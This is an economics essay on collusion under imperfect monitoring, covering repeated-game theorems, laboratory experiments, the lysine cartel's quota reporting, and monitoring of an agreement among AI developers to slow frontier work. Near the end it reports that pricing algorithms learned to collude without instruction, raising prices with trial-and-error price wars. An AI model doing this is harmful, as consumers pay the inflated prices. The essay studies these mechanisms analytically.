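In *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, Kim and Obara (2023) prove a general version of this for very patient players. Such players can do at least as well with a precise signal that rarely arrives as with a noisy one that arrives every period, since they can ignore the periods without news and wait. Suppose an inspector visits the partners on one randomly chosen day in ten, after they have decided whether to work, and finds fault 10 percent of the time if both worked and 30 percent if one didn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so each partner earns 0.5 without any delay.

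Kim and Obara's result also covers games in which conditions such as demand change over time, partly in response to what the players do. In these games, Kandori's result can fail for players with a given degree of patience, because a change in conditions may be good evidence of cheating and yet leave the players unable to punish it severely. This stops mattering when players are very patient, and better public signals help again.

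### Choosing how fast to be

Firms might choose to be slow if slower firms can collude and faster ones can't. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider firms that choose their period length Δ before competing, when a short period costs no more than a long one. If each firm can see the other's choice, they choose an intermediate length in the most profitable equilibrium. In the two-firm market, that length would be about six years if the worst they can threaten is a return to competition, and longer if they can threaten a harsher price war.

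If firms choose in secret how long to hold their output fixed, both choose the shortest possible period. Suppose they have agreed to set output once a year at the monopoly split, with a price war if the year's average price falls more than 2.89 standard deviations below normal, but one firm has secretly kept the ability to adjust at midyear. If the average price for the first six months is one standard deviation above normal, the chance of a price war if both firms keep to the agreed output is about one in five million, so the firm can produce somewhat more for the rest of the year at almost no risk. If the average is one standard deviation below normal, that chance is about one in a thousand, and the firm can cut output to reduce it.

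Both firms want this option because it is worth having whatever the other firm does, so the agreement fails for the same reason as the one based on a two-day average.

An agreement to check prices only once a month does not restore cooperation if each firm can secretly check them every day. Partners therefore need a bookkeeper whom neither of them can persuade to show the books early. A trade association can fill this role for a cartel, as one did when it collected the lysine producers' output figures every month.

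In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2017), Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cartels can also benefit from withholding information from their members, not only from delaying it. A firm that knows more about its rivals' prices and sales can cheat more profitably. The paper gives conditions under which a cartel whose members sell mainly in their home markets does best to keep these figures private.

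## Can patience, secret tests or communication get round the result?

Delaying reports or slowing actions changes the market itself. Firms that can't do either might still hope to collude if they care enough about the future.

### More patience

For any fixed period length Δ, however short, the most that firms can earn approaches the full monopoly profit as the discount rate r approaches zero. For any fixed r, it approaches the one-shot equilibrium payoff as Δ approaches zero. Sannikov and Skrzypacz state both results, which are consistent with each other. Economists often summarize the theory of repeated games by saying that players can cooperate when the discount factor is close to one. The discount factor is e^(−rΔ), so it approaches one in both cases, but shortening Δ also worsens the evidence in each period, which lowering r does not do.

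The table shows the most that firms in the two-firm market can gain over competing if they always act alike and can threaten zero profit forever. A perfect cartel would gain 12.5 percent.

| Decisions per year | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 365 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Patient firms have more to lose from a price war, so they can wait for a lower price before starting one. But the bell curve falls so steeply that this gains them little. With 100 decisions a year, cutting the discount rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent makes the future a hundred times as valuable, yet lowers the best cutoff only from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations below the mean.

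No real firm is patient enough to make up for short periods between decisions. To keep half the gains of a perfect cartel, firms that make 100 decisions a year would need a discount rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ a year. With daily decisions, they would need about 10⁻⁶⁵. The required rate falls roughly like e^(−k/Δ), where Δ is the length of a period and k is a constant, so halving the period roughly squares the rate.

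Unlimited patience helps firms collude only because extreme prices can be arbitrarily strong evidence of cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast their market with a partnership that Radner, Myerson and Maskin studied in 1986, in which each period ends in success or failure. A single failure is only limited evidence that a partner shirked, so the partners fall short of full cooperation by at least a fixed amount at every discount rate.

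### A limit that holds for every scheme

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, study what happens when patience and the quality of evidence change together. They prove that in any equilibrium, and for any way of cheating,

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over the whole course of the game. The payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff per period changes as the players' actions change. Detectability measures how differently the signals behave when someone cheats. If a signal y has probability p(y) when everyone complies and p′(y) when someone cheats, detectability is

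Σ p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)]².

To deter cheating, a player's future payoff has to depend on the signals, and it has to vary more if the signals are weak. This variation has to come from real differences in what the player earns from period to period and, because of discounting, fairly soon. Players can make the incentives on one day very strong by letting a lot depend on that day's signals, but this weakens the incentives on other days.

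In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, each of two players earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone earns 2 and the other loses 1. A separate signal about each player is correct 60 percent of the time. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the bound limits their average payoff to 0.87. If the signals are correct only 51 percent of the time, detectability falls about a hundredfold. For the limit to stay the same, 1 − δ has to fall by about the same factor, which puts δ at about 0.999.

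The bound holds whether the signals are public or private. It holds even if the players see no signals and a neutral mediator sees them all and tells the players what to do, so it also limits the schemes with secrets and mediators discussed below.

With Brownian signals, detectability and 1 − δ both shrink in proportion to Δ, so their ratio approaches a constant. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this the edge case between their conditions for failure and success. In the two-firm market at a discount rate of 10 percent, the bound requires only that each firm's profit vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0024, or 2 percent of what it earns from the monopoly split. This figure barely depends on how often the firms decide. Fast-moving firms therefore have enough evidence in total, but they fail to collude because they can't tell who cheated and because they react to each piece of evidence as it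 arrives.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If there is a separate public signal about each player and no signal is too rare, players can cooperate when detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ. The necessary and sufficient conditions are far apart. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example with very short periods, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least 2 for both players to earn 0.9, and they prove that 339 is enough. Still, making up for weak evidence takes exponentially more patience in the two-firm market than it does here.

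Larger groups need more information in total to cooperate. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups in which noise affects each player's action independently. They measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the most information the signals can carry about the players' actions. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate.

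### Testing a rival in secret

The 2007 theorem covers only strategies that depend on public prices. A firm also knows its own past output, and strategies that depend on a player's own past actions are called private strategies. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) shows that players can sometimes use this knowledge to interpret the public signal better.

Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and the other player loses 1. Both see a signal that is bad 10 percent of the time if both cooperate, 20 percent if one defects and 90 percent if both do. The signal probabilities come from an example in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

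If the players are supposed to cooperate all the time, a bad signal is only twice as likely when one of them cheats, and the earlier formula, u − g/(ℓ − 1), limits them to 2 − 1 = 1 each. But if one player defects on purpose, a bad signal appears 20 percent of the time when the other cooperates and 90 percent when the other defects. This raises the likelihood ratio from 2 to 4.5, so an occasional defection is a good test of the other player.

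A player using Kandori and Obara's kind of strategy is in one of two states. In the friendly state, it usually cooperates but occasionally defects as a test. It ignores bad signals on days when it cooperated, but a bad signal after a test may lead it to switch to the hostile state, in which it defects until a good signal prompts it to switch back. The probabilities of testing and switching make the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting in either state, so neither player needs to know which state the other is in. With the numbers above, very patient players can make the tests very rare and earn close to 2 − 1/3.5, or 1.71, each.

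The two firms could try the same thing, with one of them occasionally changing its output in secret and treating that period's price as a test of its rival. This helps if an extra unit from the rival lowers the price more at the new total output than at the usual one. In the market where the price is 1 − Q, an extra unit always lowers the expected price by one unit, so the firm learns no more from a test than from an ordinary period.

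When demand is curved, a test may be more informative, but only by a limited factor. A test that doubles the effect of cheating on the price helps about as much as halving the noise, and shortening the period to a quarter of its length cancels that benefit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that as long as the slope of demand is limited, the chance of a false alarm is still of order √Δ, which is too high for collusion to be profitable when the period length Δ is short.

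This rules out the main known use of private strategies, but not every use. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conjecture, but don't prove, that firms can't collude using any private strategy when Δ is very short.

They also point out a possible exception among public strategies when firms randomize their output, a case their theorem doesn't cover. If each firm sometimes produces at a capacity limit, it can't secretly produce more at those times, which may make it possible to tell the two firms' deviations apart. Payments between the firms might then sustain some collusion. Without a capacity limit, randomizing doesn't help, because one extra unit from either firm still has the same effect on the price.

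### What if nobody knows the exact discount rate?

Players who test each other at random must be indifferent between testing and not testing. Suppose Kandori and Obara's players set their probabilities for a discount factor of 0.99. A slightly more patient player strictly prefers to cooperate and stops testing, while a slightly less patient player always defects.

Cavounidis and colleagues therefore look for equilibria that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor. They call them Blackwell equilibria, after a similar criterion that David Blackwell introduced for single decision-makers in 1962. When players see each other's actions, this requirement costs them little. Under imperfect public monitoring, it generally rules out public strategies that randomize, except when the players are simply playing a one-shot equilibrium. (The proof assumes that they have no public source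 of randomness, such as a coin that everyone can see.)

In the example above, players who use only public strategies can raise their payoff from 1 to 1.04 by defecting about 5 percent of the time, since this too makes the signal more informative. They lose that gain if they don't know the discount factor exactly, but they can still get 1 because the incentives supporting that payoff are strict.

Private signals make collusion even harder. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if each player sees its own signal and the signals' errors are independent, players in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma can only repeat the one-shot equilibrium.

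### Secret instructions

A mediator can arrange secret tests without requiring anyone to be indifferent. Rahman (2014) argues in *The Power of Communication* that firms can use communication to collude even with flexible output, Brownian prices and no side payments. He proposes two methods, secret monitoring and infrequent coordination.

A two-person partnership is the simplest example of secret monitoring. Each partner can work or shirk, and both see a noisy revenue that rises with the number who work. Before each period, a mediator privately tells each partner to work or, with a small probability, to shirk. The mediator publishes the instructions at the end of the period. If only one partner was told to shirk, the other was being tested. The tested partner gains a future advantage at the shirker's expense if revenue rose, and loses the same amount to the shirker if it fell.

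A partner who is told to work doesn't know whether this is a test, so it works. A partner who is told to shirk obeys because it wants to shirk anyway and benefits if revenue falls. It can't reduce its effort any further to collect that reward, whereas the monopolist in the turn-taking scheme could overproduce to collect a similar one.

*The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) proves that very patient players can come close to full cooperation this way. In the earlier example of a business with many small customers, fast-moving partners could average at most 1.5 each by taking turns, but with secret monitoring they could approach 2.

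In the Cournot market, Rahman finds that this method works only if the firms can identify someone who obeyed. Otherwise they again have to punish everyone, and false alarms again cost too much. Infrequent coordination is meant for that case. The mediator divides time into long blocks and does the following:

1. In each period, it secretly tells each firm how much to produce. It usually names half the monopoly output, but occasionally a larger or smaller amount.
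2. It keeps a secret score for each firm. When the price rises, the firm's score tends to go up if its rival had unusual instructions and down if its rival had the usual ones. When the price falls, the score moves up or down with equal probability.
3. At the end of the block, it publishes all the instructions and scores. A firm whose score is above a cutoff loses some of its future profit.

The mediator sets the probabilities so that a firm's score has no tendency to rise or fall if the firm produces what it is told to, but drifts upward if it produces any other amount.

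The firms see every price as it arrives, but they don't know how it affects their scores, so they can't adjust to it as the firms that judged prices over two days could. A price rise is bad for a firm if its rival had unusual instructions and good if the rival didn't, and for an obedient firm the two possibilities cancel out. The threat of punishment therefore stays in place throughout the block. This has much the same effect as batching the reports, but the mediator has to hide only the instructions and scores, not the price.

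Rahman lets Δ shrink to zero first and then makes the firms patient. This order destroys collusion in public equilibria, but Rahman's very patient firms can still come close to the full monopoly profit by using very long blocks.

### How well would Rahman's scheme work?

The score can detect cheating only if an extra unit of output affects the price differently depending on what the rival produces. With the straight-line demand of the two-firm market, the effect is always the same, so no suitable score exists. Rahman shows that none exists for exponential demand either. The score does work in his main example, where the price is Q^(−e) with e between 0 and 1.

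Even then, the score doesn't deter very slight overproduction. If a firm produces h units too much, its profit rises in proportion to h, but its score drifts upward only in proportion to h². To get close to full collusion, Rahman has to assume that firms can't make arbitrarily small changes, for example because they produce in whole batches or pay a fixed cost to adjust output. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, firms can change their output by any amount.

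The patience required can also be extreme. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other player earns −1. Over a year, the public signal averages 1 if both cooperate, −1 if one defects and 0 if both defect, with a standard deviation of 1. If the mediator tells each player to defect 10 percent of the time, then under Rahman's formulas the players can earn 0.5 each only with blocks of about 47 years and a discount rate below roughly 0.05 percent. If the signal were ten times as clear, blocks of about six months and a discount rate of 5 percent would be enough. Rahman chose the cutoff in these formulas to keep the proof simple and left open which cutoff is best, so a better scheme might need less patience.

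The mediator needs only the public price and its own instructions. It doesn't need to see what the firms produce, and it has no power to punish them. But it must keep each firm's instructions secret from the other. A firm that knew its rival's instructions could work out how each price had probably moved its own score and overproduce once it was safely below the cutoff.

Rahman notes that a machine could do the mediator's job, and that a trade association could be part of such a system. In some cases the firms can do without a mediator by choosing their own outputs at random and declaring them in advance, with the declarations kept secret until the end of the block. But each firm then has to be indifferent between the outputs it might declare, and Rahman acknowledges that this method isn't always a good substitute. Theorists have shown how players can replace a mediator with ordinary conversation,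 but that requires at least four players.

### Comparing sales

Communication can also help when firms have private information about the market. In Stigler's market with secret discounts, each firm sees its own sales but not its rival's prices or sales. Suppose each firm's sales are high half the time. If both firms charge the agreed price, the same customers' demand mostly drives both firms' sales, so sales are both high or both low 90 percent of the time. If one firm secretly cuts its price, its rival's sales barely change on average, but their sales match only half the time.

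A firm that sees only its own sales learns almost nothing from this. But if both firms announce their sales at the same time, a mismatch is five times as likely when one of them has cheated. If they punish mismatches, the loss from false alarms is only a quarter of the gain from cheating.

Spector raises the obvious objection to such reports, that a firm could undercut its competitors and misreport its sales at the same time. In this example, lying doesn't help. A firm that kept to the agreed price is most likely to match its rival's report if it tells the truth. A firm that cut its price can no longer predict its rival's report, so it has an even chance of a mismatch whatever it reports.

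Awaya and Krishna studied markets of this kind in 2016. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that Awaya and Krishna's analysis relies on cheating that changes the firms' joint pattern of signals much more than it changes the signals the rival sees alone. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021) gives a continuous-time example in which news about the other player's past actions arrives as Poisson events and players can't cooperate without communicating.

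These reports wouldn't help the firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, because both already see the same price. Each firm's only private information is its own output, and a firm that overproduced could report that it had complied. Rahman's mediator gets round this by giving the firms different instructions, which creates private information that the market doesn't provide.

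## What do experiments and real cartels show?

In theory, faster moves help rivals cooperate if they can see each other's actions, but eventually make cooperation impossible if they see only a noisy joint result. Economists have tested both predictions in experiments with students playing for money. Court records and antitrust decisions show how real cartels monitored their members.

### When players can see each other's moves

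In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students anonymously for 60-second games in which each player could cooperate or defect. If both cooperated for the whole minute, each earned 10 points. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned points at a rate of 14 or 18 per minute, and the other earned nothing. If both defected, each earned points at a rate of 4 or 8 per minute.

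Some pairs could switch at any moment and saw each other's choices almost immediately. Other pairs could move only eight times during the minute, and some only once. The table shows the median share of time that experienced pairs spent cooperating.

| Lone defector earns | Each earns if both defect | One move | Eight moves | Moves at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
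| 18 | 4 | 0% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| 14 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 18 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |
| All games | | 0% | 25.0% | 89.3% |

When players could move at any time, most pairs were cooperating within five seconds and continued until the last few seconds. If one player defected, the other typically followed in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting rarely gained anyone more than a cent. In further sessions with between two and 60 moves a minute, cooperation increased steadily as moves became more frequent. At 60 moves a minute, it was almost as common as when players could move at any time.

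The standard theory of repeated games predicts no cooperation here, because everyone knows when the game will end. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, which pushes defection back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain that players cooperate because they risk little by waiting for the other to defect first. Let x be what a lone defector earns, y what each earns if both defect, and τ the time a player needs to react, as a fraction of the minute. A player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible plan.

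If x is 14 and y is 4, a player who reacts in 0.6 seconds loses only 0.08 points. A player who has only eight moves and must wait for the next one can lose a full point, a tenth of the payoff from cooperation.

### When players see only a noisy price

The most direct test of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's prediction is the experiment in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019). It uses the market described earlier, in which two firms each produce three or four units and see only a noisy price.

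The experiment involved 288 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Depending on their group, they had to keep their output fixed for one, two or three periods. After each block, the computer ended the game with a probability of 10, 18 or 26 percent, respectively, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 10 percent per period. Everyone played seven games, each with a new partner. A participant could expect to earn about €29 if everyone always cooperated and €10 if nobody ever did.

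In theory, the players can collude only if output stays fixed for two periods. However, the margin is very small. Let α and β again be the chances of a price war without and with cheating, and let δ be the chance that the game continues after a block. Because the extra profit from cheating equals the profit from cooperating, at 2 per period, the players comply only if

β − 2α ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

False alarms, which occur with probability α, weaken deterrence and also reduce the value of the agreement that a cheat would lose. The table compares the minimum that deterrence requires with the most that any price cutoff can achieve.

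| Output fixed for | β − 2α must be at least | Best cutoff achieves | Can the players collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 11.1 percentage points | 10.4 | No |
| Two periods | 22.0 percentage points | 22.5 | Yes |
| Three periods | 35.1 percentage points | 32.3 | No |

The best cutoff falls short of the requirement by only 0.7 percentage points when output stays fixed for one period, and exceeds it by only 0.6 when output stays fixed for two. A slight reluctance to cheat could therefore make cooperation work in the one-period case, and a slight misjudgment of the odds could make it fail in the two-period case. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may differ too little between the groups to produce a strong effect.

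Half of the participants couldn't communicate. They cooperated in 27.7 percent of decisions when output stayed fixed for one period, 24.1 percent for two and 22.9 percent for three. The differences are not statistically significant, and cooperation fell in all three groups as people gained experience.

The participants reacted to prices much as the theory assumes. Those who had been cooperating tended to stop after a low price, while those already producing four units didn't go back to three after a high price.

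A 2012 report on the first 96 participants, also by Bigoni and colleagues, had given the theory more support. Cooperation declined with experience at one and three periods but not at two, and in the last two games it was highest at two, but the difference between one and two periods wasn't significant. The pattern disappeared after the researchers added a third session for each group.

### What a two-minute chat changed

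The low cooperation at two periods is consistent with the theory, under which collusion there is possible but not guaranteed. Competing all the time is also an equilibrium, and players who can't communicate may fail to coordinate on anything better. Bigoni and colleagues therefore let the other half of the participants exchange messages for two minutes before each game.

| Output fixed for | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Initial cooperation with chat lasted | Average length of games with chat |
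|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 27.7% | 70.1% | 2.9 periods | 10.0 periods |
| Two periods | 24.1% | 73.9% | 5.9 periods | 17.5 periods |
| Three periods | 22.9% | 66.0% | 3.1 periods | 11.8 periods |

Cooperation roughly tripled in all three groups. It was highest in the two-period group, as the predicted hump shape implies, but the differences between the raw rates are not significant. Initial cooperation, before either player first produced four units, lasted about twice as long in the two-period group as in the others, and this difference is significant in simple comparisons of the groups.

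These results are harder to interpret because, by chance, the games at two periods went on much longer (last column of the table). This gave players more time to keep cooperating but also more time for cooperation to break down. When Bigoni and colleagues adjust for the length of the games, the overall cooperation rate is 11 percentage points lower at one period than at two, and 13 points lower at three periods than at two. Both differences are significant. For initial cooperation, however, the difference between one and two periods is no longer significant after the adjustment, and the difference between two and three is only marginally significant.

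The messages suggest that the players understood the problem. One participant wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Two students read all 504 chats without knowing which group each came from. They found discussions of leniency, such as waiting for more evidence before punishing a low price, in 18.5 percent of chats at one period, 9.5 percent at two and 4.8 percent at three. The one-period players had the most reason to discuss false alarms because they had to judge a single noisy price. Threats were also about twice as common at one period as in the other groups.

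Pairs that discussed leniency also cooperated for longer at one and two periods, though not at three. This doesn't prove that the discussion helped, because more cooperative people may be more likely to bring up leniency. Cooperation lasted longer in all three groups when players made promises. Reluctance to break promises may explain why people cooperated so often even where purely selfish players couldn't sustain collusion.

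The experiment weakly supports the predicted hump, and only among players who could talk. Chat had a far larger effect than how long output stayed fixed. The experiment also reveals little about very short periods, where the theorem predicts that collusion becomes worthless, because no group made decisions more than three times as often as another.

In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, by contrast, faster moves had a large and clear effect. One likely reason is that players could see each other's actions, but the two experiments also differ in their payoffs, their range of speeds and whether players knew when the game would end. A cleaner test would change only what the players can see. Bigoni and colleagues also suggest varying how often information arrives while keeping the speed of decisions fixed, and comparing continuous noise with sudden good or bad news.

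### How the lysine cartel monitored its members

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers feed to pigs and chickens to make them grow. In the early 1990s, five companies produced almost all of it. Two of them, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States and Cheil of South Korea, had recently entered the market, and the resulting price war had pushed the price down to about 70 cents a pound.

*United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, describes how the producers tried to end the price war. In June 1992, ADM and two Japanese producers met in Mexico City and agreed to raise the price but couldn't agree on how much each company would sell. The price rose to $1.05 that summer. By the spring of 1993 it was falling again, because each company could win customers by undercutting the agreed price, and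 the others then had to match the lower price.

The members suspected one another but couldn't easily prove anything. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed ADM for the low prices. The company was in fact overproducing, but ADM's Mark Whitacre replied that "one can point a lot of fingers", as Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount.

In late 1993 the lysine producers agreed on sales quotas. ADM's quota for 1994 was 67,000 tons, out of an expected world market of 245,000. Each company telephoned its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto, an executive at the Japanese producer Ajinomoto. A company that sold more than its quota over the year had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Mimoto later testified that with sales guaranteed in this way, "lowering the price is very silly".

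The new agreement held. The price stayed at the agreed level of $1.20 in January and February 1994, and members' reported sales for the year were close to their quotas. ADM sold 68,334 tons, about 2 percent above its quota. The cartel ended only in 1995, after the FBI raided the offices of ADM and an Ajinomoto subsidiary. Whitacre had been secretly recording meetings for the FBI.

| | Price agreement, 1992–93 | Quota agreement, from late 1993 |
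|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of cheating | The price of lysine | Each company's reported sales |
| When members judged it | As prices changed | Monthly, with a settlement for the year |
| Could they tell who cheated? | Not reliably | Yes, if the reports were honest |
| Response to cheating | Rivals matched the lower price | The company above its quota bought from the others |

Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that the cartel succeeded because it removed two of the three conditions of their theorem. Monthly totals replaced information that arrived continuously, and company figures replaced a price that depended only on total output. They also argue that if the members had only set a new target price and threatened a price war, the agreement would have failed again.

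### Why one cartel can't settle the question

The lysine cartel fits the theory, but it can't show which change mattered, the monthly interval or the company figures. Monthly totals might have been enough even if they had covered only the whole industry, since monthly average prices alone made some collusion possible in the two-firm market. Company figures might also have been enough without the monthly interval, because they let a cartel charge the company that cheated and compensate the others.

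Compensation may have been essential too. In the market Harrington and Skrzypacz analyzed, where prices are secret and sales are public, company figures alone don't help if the only punishment is a price war that hurts everyone. The lysine producers began three practices at about the same time: collecting company figures, totaling them monthly and paying compensation.

Other circumstances also changed. In the summer of 1993, before the quotas existed, strong commodity markets had let the producers raise the lysine price several times. ADM then threatened to flood the market if its rivals refused to agree on quotas. ADM's vice chairman, Michael Andreas, also urged Ajinomoto to take pricing decisions away from its local sales agents, which would have made unauthorized discounts less likely.

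The early failure isn't a clean test of the theorem either, because the theorem assumes that firms choose how much to produce and all receive the same market price. Lysine producers negotiated prices privately with each customer. Their first agreement may have failed simply because it set no quotas and no punishment for breaking it.

Many other cartels monitored their members in a similar way. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several, including those in citric acid, vitamins and choline chloride, another feed additive. The citric acid producers reported their sales every month, and companies that exceeded their annual quotas had to buy from the others the following year. At one meeting, the cartel decided that the company Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. The US Department of Justice also notes that score sheets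 and compensation schemes recur in international cartels.

Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, officials measured each country's output every month. A country that exceeded its quarterly quota paid $4 per ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 per ton. Even the railroad cartel of the 1880s that inspired Green and Porter's model of price wars collected data on each member's market share.

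These cases are good evidence that cartels want to know what each member sells. But so many of them combine periodic reporting, sales figures for each member, and compensation between members that more cases like them wouldn't show which feature matters most. Finding out would require comparing them with cartels that received only monthly industry totals, or that saw each member's sales immediately.

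Company reports also create a new way to cheat, since a member can sell too much and then understate its sales. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, so the reported figures may make compliance look better than it was. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) show that members can still have an incentive to report honestly if total demand doesn't vary too much. If everyone knows that customers bought 100 tons but the reports add up to 90, someone must have lied, and the members can punish everyone without knowing who it was. The more uncertain total demand is, the easier it is to blame missing tons on weak demand.

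### Posted prices and pricing algorithms

The theorem doesn't apply to sellers that post their prices publicly. A petrol station owner can read a rival's price on the sign across the road, so he doesn't need to infer it from his own sales, which may vary randomly from day to day. When sellers can see each other's prices, responding faster to a price cut makes undercutting less profitable, as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

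In the early 1990s, a computerized system called ATPCO let airlines see each other's fares and change their own quickly. Friedman and Oprea cite the US Department of Justice's conclusion that this helped airlines keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. The system made fares both more visible and faster to change, so we can't separate the two effects in this case either.

The same distinction matters for pricing software. Two online shops whose programs read each other's posted prices every few minutes have almost perfect monitoring, however noisy their sales are, so the programs' speed is no reason to expect collusion to fail. Collusion could fail for the reason in the theorem if the programs controlled hidden output and observed only a noisy market price. It is also harder to monitor prices if sellers give secret discounts from the posted price, which is the problem Stigler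 described.

Pricing programs can learn to collude even when monitoring is imperfect. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), using a market based on Green and Porter's model. Their programs learned by trial and error, without communicating or being told to collude. Low prices set off temporary price wars, whether the cause was cheating or weak demand. The programs acted in periods of fixed length, so the result is consistent with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem, which rules out collusion only when periods become very short.

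## Do AI developers' decisions and the public evidence about them fit the model?

An agreement among AI developers to slow down would face the same problem as a cartel. Each developer would gain by training or releasing a stronger model while its rivals held back, and none can see what the others do internally. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of other American developers soon voiced support.

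Sannikov and Skrzypacz wrote about output and prices, so applying their theorem to AI developers is an inference, not a published result. Developers nearly meet its first condition because they can change much of what they do within days. They don't meet the other two, because the public evidence about them arrives late and mostly in separate events, and it usually shows which developer is responsible.

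### How fast can a developer change course?

Some of AI developers' decisions are slow. A large data center takes a year or more to build. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. If restraint meant only building no new data centers and starting no large pretraining runs, developers would resemble firms that set output a few times a year.

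A developer uses the same chips to serve customers, run experiments and train models, and it can move them between these uses in days. It can also keep improving a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broad capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

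Better training methods have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments rather than one big training run.

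Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places 179 models on a single capability scale. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no change to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, better methods alone would raise capabilities by about 0.3 points a year. Leading models actually improved by about 0.55 points a year, so a developer that stopped increasing its training compute might still advance at more than half its usual speed. (It might advance more slowly if it also had less computing power for experiments.)

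The gain from secretly moving chips into research is harder to estimate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate restraint with a developer that cuts its capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same staff, a developer in that model that promised to cut to 20 percent but secretly stayed at 66 percent would progress about 1.7 times as fast as promised. It could also stop cheating within days if it expected an inspection.

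### What can rivals see?

Firms in the 2007 model all see the market price at the same time. AI developers must instead infer what their rivals are doing from new releases, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), published safety reports, purchases of chips and power, and leaks. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside the companies.

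Benchmark scores are public and frequent, but they are a noisy guide to a developer's conduct. Ho and colleagues simulated how soon such scores would reveal that progress had doubled in speed, and found that it took two to three months under realistic conditions. But when progress hadn't sped up, their method still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and they recommend treating its results only as a reason to investigate further.

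Suppose developers punished each other on that evidence alone. Even if the method caught every cheat, its likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. By the earlier formula, false alarms would reduce the value of cooperation by at least 0.61 times the gain from cheating. Cooperation would be worthless if the gain from cheating were more than about 1.6 times the gain from cooperation. The tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

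Outsiders can learn little about any one developer from purchases of chips and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Outsiders also misjudge how much computing power it took to train a particular model. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that people often overestimate what it took to train the company's models, 机器之心 reports. In 2025 Anthropic corrected one such estimate, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025).

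If training a strong model takes less computing power than people thought, it is easier to train one unnoticed. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raised this worry in *backslashN's Shortform* after reading Kaplan's figures. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures cover most of the models but not all, so Anthropic's strongest ones may well have used more computing power.

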